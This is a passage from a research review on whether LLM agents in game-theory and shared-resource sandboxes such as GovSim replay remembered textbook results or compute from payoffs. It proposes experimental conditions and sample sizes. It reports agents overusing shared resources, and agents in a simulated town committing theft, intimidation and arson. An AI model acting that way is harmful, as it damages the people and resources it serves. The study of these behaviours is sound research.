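| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% |
| Gemma-2 | 50% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |

Seven of the eleven contributed more at the end than at the start, and three stayed at the same level. Of all twelve models, only Qwen3-32B showed the well-known decline, and its contributions started at about the level where people's finish. In the prisoner's dilemma, none of the twelve had an average cooperation rate within the human range. Ten were far above it and two were close to zero.

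The first rounds could match human results because the model recalls the literature, which reports that people start at about half, or because half is an obvious compromise when dividing 20 points between oneself and a group. Qwen3-14B gave exactly half in the first round of every run, whereas the human average combines people who give very different amounts.

A simple program can reproduce the decline. Bin Tareaf ran one that bases its contribution on what the others gave, and its contributions fell from 48% to 7%. The language models either had no rule for responding to partners who gave less than expected or had a different rule from the program's.

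Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found flat or rising contributions in six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The agents cooperated more when told the game might continue indefinitely than when told it had a fixed number of rounds. But they didn't contribute less in the last round when the prompt pointed it out. Teo concludes that the agents retrieve a level of cooperation that suits the general type of game and then stick to it.

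Teo's explanation still involves a form of recall, and it would account for human-like openings without human-like endings. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous move would also produce a flat line, and the extra cooperation in open-ended games could come from a rough grasp of the incentives.

These models were all fairly small, and stronger ones can produce the textbook pattern. In a REFLEX run that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, contributions fell from 46% to zero over five rounds without punishment and rose from 49% to 56% with it. Across all eight models, punishment raised final contributions in 90% of runs. But in SILICA, the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. So not all models fail to reproduce this experiment. When newer models do reproduce it, comparing them with humans doesn't show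 whether they remembered the result or worked out their moves.

### A human-looking group made of different individuals

Agents can also reproduce human group results without behaving like individual humans. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large human experiment in which each player chose one move per round against all their neighbours in a network. One network was a regular grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. The other had 604 players with between two and sixteen neighbours. They called the moves "green" and "brown" so that agents would be less likely to recognise a prisoner's dilemma.

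Nine open-weight models cooperated at very different rates on the grid. The researchers chose the one closest to the human data, a version of Llama 4, for most of their further analysis. As with people, its cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and the shape of the network made little difference. Agents cooperated 29.1% of the time on the grid and 31.4% on the irregular network, compared with 36.8% and 40.5% for people.

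Some of this resemblance comes from choosing the best match out of nine. Individual behaviour is a fairer test because the researchers didn't select for it. On the grid, the standard deviation of personal cooperation rates was 17.0 percentage points for people and 6.9 for agents. On the irregular network, a population in which everyone cooperates at random with the same probability, set to the human average, came closer to the spread of individual people's rates than the agents did.

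The agents also followed different rules from people. People were more likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours had just done so, whereas agents on the grid that had just defected were less likely to. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some measures closer to the human data but didn't correct this reversal.

The individual data show that the agents did not behave like people. They also make it less likely that the agents replayed the published decline, because the agents' moves depended on what their neighbours did. From the group curve alone, a researcher might have concluded that the agents were behaving like people or replaying the decline. But Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues don't report asking the models what they recognised, so the colours may not have hidden the game.

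### Models that read much the same literature play differently

Models trained on much the same published literature can play the same game differently, which suggests that the literature alone doesn't determine how they play. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three models play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that cooperated at random with various probabilities. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people usually are, and forgave occasional defections. Llama 3, from the same company as Llama 2, took advantage of its opponent unless the opponent always cooperated.

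Differences between models can depend on a single number in the prompt. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* reports tournaments in which each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round. With a 10% chance, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85.2% of the time and GPT-4o mini 87.6%. With a 75% chance, Gemini cooperated 2.2% of the time and GPT-4o mini 95.7%.

Against an opponent that cooperates until it meets a defection and then defects for good, the chance of the match ending after each round affects which strategy earns more. If a match lasts n rounds on average, cooperating throughout earns 3n points, and defecting throughout earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or n + 4. At a 10% chance of ending, n is about 10, so cooperating earns 30 points and defecting 14. At 75%, n is 4/3, so cooperating earns 4 points and defecting about 5.3. Gemini changed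 its play in the direction of these incentives, and GPT-4o mini did not. But each tournament ran only once, and GPT-4o mini's rate at 75% comes from 194 decisions because it was eliminated early.

The broadest comparison, Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, covers 25 models and 38 games. With random letters as action labels, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in coordination games and in tests of how many steps ahead they reasoned. Between model generations, cooperation fell at OpenAI, from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose at Google, from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash.

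These rates should be read with care, because the nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, once per combination, while the other sixteen also played one another. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more if its opponents do. But different opponents can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates. After an opponent cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

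The models differed most clearly in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in any round.

This variety is strong evidence against one shared script, but weaker evidence against recall in general. The literature on the prisoner's dilemma contains several scripts, and GPT-5 Nano's play fits the theoretical one. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection in the last round also appears in game theory, where a player builds a reputation and then exploits it. The models may all have learned the same set of answers, and later training may determine which one each model gives. Affonso suggests something similar, attributing the models' shared competence to general training text and their different levels of cooperation to each company's later training. The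 study can't confirm this because no two of its models differ only in their later training.

### What a mismatch with people leaves open

Agents that start out playing like people and then diverge, or that can't produce an effect the model predicts, are not replaying a published experiment from beginning to end. They may still rely on narrower kinds of recall, such as remembering a typical opening move, as Teo's explanation suggests, or reacting to a word like "Cooperate", as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's models did.

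A model may also have a general habit of being agreeable, learned in training, that it brings to every game. In a REFLEX task based on an experiment with online comments, GLM-5.3 correctly predicted that giving a comment an initial upvote would attract more upvotes. But in the run that Zheng and colleagues describe, all twelve agents upvoted the comment whether its starting score was +1, 0 or −1, so there was no effect to measure. The agents could behave this way without remembering the original study.

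Some of this niceness seems to come from the training that turns a model into an assistant. Before that training, Teo's models contributed about 12 percentage points less in the first round of the public goods game. But the training can't explain all of it, because Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that one model's pull towards "Cooperate" was stronger before such training.

Agents may fail to reproduce an effect and still be following a textbook story. One REFLEX task compares a shared resource whose users can see what each person takes with one where they see only the total. Seeing individual behaviour helped in the human study. It made no difference among the agents, which in both versions cut the stock from 80 units to about 27 in the first round and usually exhausted it later. By REFLEX's measure, the agents failed to reproduce the experiment, but in both conditions they overused the resource,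 as the tragedy of the commons describes. Comparing the two conditions can't show whether they remembered that story or were simply greedy.

Agents may also neither recall the textbook result nor reason about the game, like those that ignored the changed ultimatum rules in SILICA. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14.3% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22.2% after its opponent defected. This pattern is unlike human behaviour or any standard strategy, and it rewards opponents for defecting.

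A match with human results can be just as uninformative. Researchers often call a simulated effect equivalent to a human one if the difference is reliably smaller than a chosen margin. Shao and colleagues point out that a simulation with no effect at all passes this test whenever

size of the human effect + 1.645 × its standard error < margin.

If people changed by 0.05 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.04, the left side is about 0.12. With a margin of 0.20, agents that ignored the treatment completely would pass.

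Shao and colleagues re-examined GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments, using a margin of 0.20. GPT-4 passed on 58, but a prediction of zero would also have passed on 42 of those. The other 16 are evidence that GPT-4 predicted something, since an unresponsive model would be expected to produce fewer than two such passes.

They also simulated two experiments about climate attitudes with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model passed three of four tests on what respondents intended to do, but a prediction of no effect would have passed all four. The intentions matched even though the beliefs that the experiments were meant to change barely moved. Simulated respondents' beliefs about what other people think moved by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 in people.

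## Testing a shared-resource sandbox for recall

Agents that exhaust a shared resource may be recalling the tragedy of the commons, getting the arithmetic wrong, or just taking as much as they can. The original version of GovSim, the best-known sandbox of this kind, can't separate these explanations, but a few changes to its rules would largely do so.

### GovSim's rules and first results

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch. The program then announces the catches, and the agents discuss them. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. Otherwise, the run ends after 12 months.

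A full lake can lose 50 tons and recover, because the other 50 double to 100. Each agent can therefore catch 10 tons a month, or 120 over the year. If each catches 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and each agent's total for the year is 20 tons.

GovSim has two other scenarios with the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a common pasture, and each sheep eats a hectare of grass. In the other, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1% of the water.

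Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, with five runs per story. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo at 40%. Most of the others used up the resource within two months. These models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave each agent a memory based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" It warned that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. This "universalisation" prompt lengthened survival by four months on average. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, later traced most of the gain to the number rather than the moral principle. The prompt had largely given agents the answer, so they did not need to recall or calculate it.

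Piatti and colleagues think that most models failed because they couldn't predict the effects of taking too much. They gave the models separate problems to solve, including choosing a sustainable catch without a group. Accuracy on that problem accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. This fits poor arithmetic better than recall of the tragedy of the commons, though almost any test of ability might have correlated with survival among models that differed so much in strength. The speed of the collapses is also slight evidence against recall, since the textbook commons usually declines over years and these agents often emptied theirs in a month.

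### Replications and new versions

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran the fishery simulation three times per model. The models from the original study passed or failed as they had before. The team also put one GPT-4o mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents. The GPT-4o mini agent overfished in the first month, then cut its catch to a sustainable level after the others objected, and the fish stock survived. An agent replaying the textbook story of a ruined commons would have had little reason to stop overfishing.

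Model size matters less than it did in 2024. Silverio et al. found that a 14-billion-parameter model trained to reason could keep the lake's fish from running out. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* that reasoning-trained models did better than general models of similar size. However, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had found that reasoning models tended to free-ride in the public goods game. The two results may be compatible, because a model that works out the payoffs has reason to show restraint in a fishery with many months left but to contribute nothing in a single round of a public goods game.

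Newer models' training data may also include material about GovSim. Piatti and colleagues published its code and prompts in 2024, and anyone who read the paper would know that the answer is 10 tons each. A recent model's success in the original fishery is therefore weaker evidence of calculation than an older model's.

Curvo and colleagues added a fourth cover story, in which housemates have to remove rubbish before the house becomes unlivable. They call this an "inverse environment", but they inverted only the story and kept the mathematics the same, so it is a disguised variant. The new story changed the results a great deal. Of the eleven models that played both versions, three preserved the lake in every run, while eight of the eleven kept the house habitable in every run.

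The researchers suggest that agents try harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. They also note that the housemates discussed taking turns, which the fishers never did, and link this to the way people share chores. That would reflect the influence of training text, but not of any published experiment. Another possibility is that some models habitually name large amounts. If agents in the house name an amount to remove, such a model would both empty the lake and clean the house. Comparing the amounts each model named in the two stories would test this.

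Results still differ between the original three stories in newer work. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (*Theory of Scene*, 2026) ran 50 games per story with a Qwen3.5 model and no communication between agents. They compared three prompts: a plain one, one that asked agents to predict the others' moves, and their own, which asked agents to work out how the group should divide the task.

| Average share of the 12 rounds survived | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
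|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 46.5% | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| Predict the other agents | 63.3% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Work out a division of the task | 99.0% | 72.0% | 84.5% |

With the plain prompt, the fishery lasted about four times as long as the river, although the arithmetic was the same. Recall of the tragedy of the commons doesn't explain how the scenarios ranked very well. Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay popularized the tragedy with the example of herders on a common pasture, so if agents were replaying it, the pasture should have fared worst. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues also found that the fishery did best, and suggested that it was easier because agents have to track only fish, rather than both sheep and grass or both pallets and water.

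*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to changing the incentives. Four agents drew on a shared energy reserve without communicating, and the prompt told each to keep its own electricity service running. The researchers varied only how fast the reserve replenished. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when replenishment could cover demand and overdrew it when it could not. They calculated that self-interested users who gave reasonable weight to later rounds would have sustained the reserve even then, and concluded that the agents behaved like impatient optimisers.

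A simpler account, that agents always request the energy they need, fits nearly as well. Such agents will preserve a reserve that can cover the need and drain one that can't. In the harshest condition, demand was 1.2 times the maximum replenishment, and requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times that maximum. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.04 to 1.48, so this account can't fully explain every model's requests. Even so, the change in outcome doesn't show that the agents noticed the change in replenishment.

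None of these studies makes restraint unprofitable or makes overuse unprofitable in every month. A test for recall needs both.

### Four sets of rules in two stories

The following design uses GovSim's fishery as the familiar story. In the disguised version, five bakeries draw on a shared tank of sourdough starter that grows back overnight. Bakers are also taught to always keep some starter, and a model could recall that lesson, so a real study should use several disguises. Each of the four sets of rules appears in both stories, which makes eight conditions.

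The first set of rules is GovSim's own. The second lowers the growth factor from 2 to 1.5. If the group takes x units from a full stock of 100, the stock recovers only when

1.5 × (100 − x) ≥ 100,

so x can be at most 33.3, or 6.67 per agent. Agents who keep taking 10 each leave 50 units, which grow to 75. They take another 50, and the remaining 25 grow to 37.5. In the third round they ask for more than there is and the stock runs out. Each agent ends up with 10 + 10 + 7.5 = 27.5 units, when taking 6.67 a round would have brought 80 over twelve rounds.

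Agents must be able to request fractions. If they can request only whole numbers and round 6.67 up to 7, the stock runs out in the eighth round, and the agents appear greedy because of a rounding error.

Lowering the growth rate exposes a memorised "10 each", but the literature on shared resources also contains two broader scripts. One is the tragedy of the commons, in which people take a lot. The other is the lesson that people should hold back, which appears in environmental writing and in Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that manage shared resources successfully. A single change to the payoffs can't make both taking a lot and holding back unprofitable.

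The third set of rules makes holding back wasteful. Whatever agents leave spoils, and 100 new units arrive in the next round regardless. Over twelve rounds, agents who take 20 units each per round get 240 each, while those who take 10 get 120 and let half the supply spoil. A group that still holds back in the fishery may be following the lesson about conservation. A group that recalls the tragedy of the commons will take everything, which is also the sensible choice under these rules.

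The fourth set of rules brings back doubling and makes overuse unprofitable. Each unit is worth 1 point, but an agent loses 2 points for each unit it takes above 10. Taking 10 earns 10 points, while taking 20 earns 20 − 2 × 10 = 0 and also damages the stock. An agent that still takes 20 is replaying the tragedy of the commons, ignoring the penalty or misreading it. This condition is easy to pass because the penalty makes 10 a fairly obvious choice. Passing is therefore weak evidence that an agent calculated, and the condition is informative mainly when an agent fails.

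The prompt shouldn't announce which round is last. If it does, and agents expect everyone to take as much as they can in round 12, a unit left in the tank in round 11 becomes two units, of which an agent can expect a fifth, or 0.4. Taking the unit in round 11 is worth 1, so self-interested agents empty the tank then. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Collapse would then be the equilibrium under GovSim's own rules and couldn't count as evidence that the agents were following a script.

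If agents don't know when the game will end, they can gain more by holding back. When the other four take 10 units each, one agent could take the remaining 60 and end the game. It would do better to take 10 a round if it expected the game to last more than six rounds.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows four of the eight conditions. The row for theory and calculation assumes that agents expect the game to continue for a long time.

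| Explanation | Fishery, stock doubles | Bakery, growth of 1.5 | Fishery, leftovers spoil | Fishery, fee above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the tragedy | Stock runs out | Overuse fades if the disguise works | Takes everything, which pays | Takes too much, at a loss |
| Replaying the lesson about conservation | Stock lasts | Restraint fades if the disguise works | Holds back and wastes stock | Takes 10 or less |
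| Repeating "10 each" | Stock lasts | Runs out in round 3 | Takes 10 and wastes half | Takes 10 |
| Reacting to a trigger word | Follows the word | Changes once the word is gone | Same as with doubling | Same as with doubling |
| Acting as the experimenter seems to expect | Follows hints in the prompt | Changes if the purpose is hidden | Depends on what the rule suggests | Probably takes 10 |
| Applying a theory or computing from payoffs | About 10 each | About 6.67 each | Takes 20 | Takes 10 |
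| Not responding, for example always taking 20 | Runs out in round 1 | Runs out in round 1 | Takes 20, which pays | Takes 20, at a loss |

A researcher who ran only the spoilage rules would mistake a group replaying the tragedy for one following incentives. A researcher who ran only the fee would make the same mistake about a group replaying the lesson about conservation. An agent that always takes 20 matches a group replaying the tragedy in three of the four columns, and only the bakery disguise can distinguish them. If the overuse continues there, habit or greed is a likelier cause than recall.

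The four conditions not shown swap the stories to measure how much the wording contributes under each set of rules. If agents waste half the fish but use all the starter when leftovers spoil, the fishing story is probably responsible. If they waste both, they may have misunderstood the spoilage rule. Asking each agent beforehand what happens to leftovers would help check whether it understood the rule.

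The prompt must also state the real rules. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) deliberately misstated them in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, telling agents that green energy would regenerate a shared biosphere when it only slowed the damage. That suits a study of misinformation, but in a test for recall it would make an agent that trusted the prompt look like one that ignored the payoffs.

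A comparison with programs that have not been trained on text would help. *Kant-Q* (2026) trains simple learning programs on GovSim's fishery by trial and error. Its method learns one action for all agents, and each of them then catches the full 120 tons. Agents can therefore preserve this lake without any knowledge of Ostrom's work. But sharing one action removes most of the dilemma, because no agent can take more while the others hold back. Programs that learn separately would be a fairer baseline for a sandbox, and a researcher could train them on all four sets of rules.

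### How many runs the test needs

Suppose the stock survives in 80% of runs in one condition and 40% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs n runs, where

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.4)² ≈ 22.3.

The 0.6 is the average of the two survival rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. Rounding up gives 23 independent runs per condition.

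GovSim's original five runs per story fall well short of this. If the stock survived in four of five runs in one condition and two of five in another, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

Eight conditions with 23 runs each make 184 runs per model. With five agents and twelve rounds per run, that is about 11,000 harvest decisions, plus any discussion. Testing whether the effect of the story differs between two sets of rules takes roughly twice as many runs per condition, because the comparison involves four uncertain rates instead of two.

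When leftovers spoil, the stock always returns to 100, so survival is useless as a measure. The researcher could instead count a run as restrained if agents leave at least a quarter of the stock in most rounds. They have to fix that threshold and the list of comparisons before the first run.

### What to report

A report on a sandbox test should include the exact prompts, including one from the middle of a run, and the exact version of each model. It should give recognition rates for every condition, since current models identify most shared-resource sandboxes in their familiar form. It should also include every variant the researcher tried, show results for several models separately, and compare the effect of each disguise with that of harmless rewording.

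Published work often leaves out more basic details. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reviewed 28 simulations to see whether another programmer could rebuild them from the paper and linked materials. In 77% of cases, how the program built its prompts and read the replies was at least partly unspecified. No study fully specified its main call to the model. One person did the scoring, so the figures are approximate.

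Downes and colleagues counted 20 open decisions in GovSim. For example, the GovSim paper defines the sustainable limit as an amount for the whole group, which is 50 tons when the lake is full. But it uses the same symbol for individual agents in the universalisation prompt and the measure of overuse, where only 10 tons makes sense. Someone rebuilding GovSim from the equations alone could tell each agent that 50 tons was safe.

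Seemingly minor details can change the result. In the naming-game experiment on conventions, the original prompt asked the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. Downes and colleagues rebuilt the game with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the original prompt, groups settled on the letter M in 7 of 20 runs. When the prompt addressed the model as the player instead, groups settled on M in all 20 runs, and about three times as fast.

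To prevent such gaps, Downes and colleagues propose a standard format that covers the agent's memory, its persona, the model settings, each call to the model and the validation. It also covers how often the program failed to read a reply and what the program did next. This could matter a lot in a simulated fishery, because if the program records every unreadable reply as a catch of zero, a group that often gives unreadable replies will appear to be limiting its catch.

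### Grading the claim

Bin Tareaf built a three-tier scale into SILICA that grades claims and not models.

| Tier | What the claim has to do |
|---|---|
| 1, exploratory | Hold in the standard version of the game for at least one model |
| 2, robust | Keep its direction in at least 80% of the altered versions, in at least three model families, and not reverse when the payoffs change |
| 3, transferable | Also match the human benchmark within a set margin, with transcripts that fit the mechanism found in people |

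None of SILICA's findings reached the third tier. Only the formation of conventions reached the second, and everything else was exploratory. Bin Tareaf added the scale after depositing the study's analysis plan, so it is better to treat the scale as a proposal than as a test planned in advance.

By this scale, most published GovSim results rank as exploratory or slightly higher. Replications have also found that larger models succeed, but nobody has tested this finding under payoffs that reward the opposite behaviour.

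SILICA's naming game exposed a flaw in using the second tier to study recall, because agreement counted as robust when agents kept agreeing at a loss. A better criterion would depend on the claim. If a researcher claims that agents respond to incentives, their behaviour should reverse when the incentives do.

The third tier matters for claims about people, but a company that wants to know whether its purchasing agents will drain a shared budget does not need them to resemble students in a laboratory.

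### Open-ended worlds and remembered fiction

One way to avoid textbook games is to build a world with no single game in it. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* is a simulated town where agents live for weeks and have to earn energy to survive. The town has a town hall, a police station, live news and more than 120 tools. The company ran five versions with ten agents each, changing only the model, and described one representative run of each.

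| Model | Recorded crimes | What happened to the population |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten alive on day 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 in 15 days | Crime still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about 4 days | The world ended early |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All dead within 7 days |
| Mixture of models | 352 | Seven died |

No published experiment shows what to expect from such a town, so agents can't copy a known result, but they may still draw on fiction. The town's rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, yet the program gave agents tools for punching, intimidation and arson. A small community with scarce energy and a tool for arson resembles the start of a story in which somebody sets a fire. One agent, Mira, voted for her own removal and described this in a diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". That choice is easier to explain as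 something a character in a novel would do than as a way to get a better payoff.

That resemblance is only suspected. All of these models were presumably trained on a lot of fiction, but their towns turned out very differently. GPT-5-mini's agents died because they neglected to gather energy, which looks more like a failure to respond than a plot from fiction. The company says the results are not causal claims about the models.

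A researcher could easily test the resemblance by renaming the arson tool "disable building", or by giving it a number and a plain description of its effects. If the fires stop when only the name changes, the word "arson" was prompting much of the behavior. Another test could make crime use more energy than it brings in. Internet access complicates any such test, since agents could in principle find accounts of the experiment while taking part in it.

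Agents in an open-ended world are therefore less likely to follow textbook scripts, but other kinds of scripts are harder to detect there. In the fishery, anyone can calculate what each agent should take and compare that profitable course with the remembered one. That comparison isn't possible in a town with 120 tools, because nobody knows what the profitable course would be.

### When recall matters for agents in use

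Some researchers would discard any result that recall could explain. Others might keep it, because deployed agents are trained on the same texts as sandbox agents. If a model drains a simulated lake because it recalls the tragedy of the commons, it could drain a shared budget for the same reason, and the budget's owner would lose the money whether or not recall was the cause.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) give some support to the second view in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*. They argue that groups of AI agents deserve study in their own right, not only as simulations of people. From that standpoint, a habit learned from text is a property of the agents, much as a habit learned from upbringing is a property of a person.

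How much recall matters depends on what the sandbox result is used to claim. Recall invalidates the claim that competition drove the agents to overuse the resource, and it weakens claims about people. A prediction about how a particular agent will behave in a particular job can still hold if the job triggers the same memory.

That condition is hard to meet. Agents in a sandbox read about lakes and fishers, but an agent that schedules computing jobs reads about queues, quotas and deadlines, and may never connect them with a commons. In GovSim, changing only the cover story increased survival several-fold, which suggests how much this can matter.

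A false alarm occurs when the sandbox leads agents to recall a bad outcome that the real job wouldn't bring to mind. Suppose a group of agents empties the fishery but manages the bakery well under the same rules. A warning that these agents will ruin any shared resource would be wrong for jobs that look more like the bakery. The warning might lead a company to install expensive controls, or to reject a model that would have done the work safely.

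False reassurance is the more dangerous error. A group of agents might preserve the fishery because its model was trained on many texts about overfishing, or about GovSim, then drain a pool of computing time that no one has described as a commons. The energy experiment gives some reason to worry about this, because recent models overdrew a reserve when the prompt mentioned only their own electricity service. But the study didn't test the same models in a fishery, so we can't tell whether a more familiar story would have saved the reserve.

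Restraint can also be a mistake, as when agents for several clinics share vaccine doses that expire that night and waste them by holding back. These agents would still get a perfect score if an evaluation measured only how much stock they left.

Shared memory also matters for safety, because a story that misleads one copy of a model is likely to mislead them all at once. A group of five copies may have no member who objects to overfishing, whereas a group of five people with different habits might have one.

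Mixing models doesn't reliably solve this. Emergence AI reports that Claude agents, which committed no crimes in a town of their own, turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed town. With one representative run of each town, this is only an indication that agents that behave well among copies of themselves may not do so among other models.

Records from agents already in use would be better evidence than another simulated town. Lee and colleagues note that platforms for open-ended agent communities already exist, but their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test whether agents there replay familiar stories. A platform's operator could look for cases where agents compete over something scarce, such as a limited number of requests, and compare their behaviour with that of the same models in a sandbox.

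Until such comparisons exist, a developer can add a ninth condition that presents GovSim's rules in the wording, tools and message formats of the intended job. If agents overuse the resource there, that is a problem whether or not the agents are recalling anything. The other eight conditions can then help the developer choose a remedy. A fee or a quota should work on agents that respond to payoffs. Agents that take too much even when it lowers their payoff will probably ignore a fee, and need a hard limit or a differently worded task.
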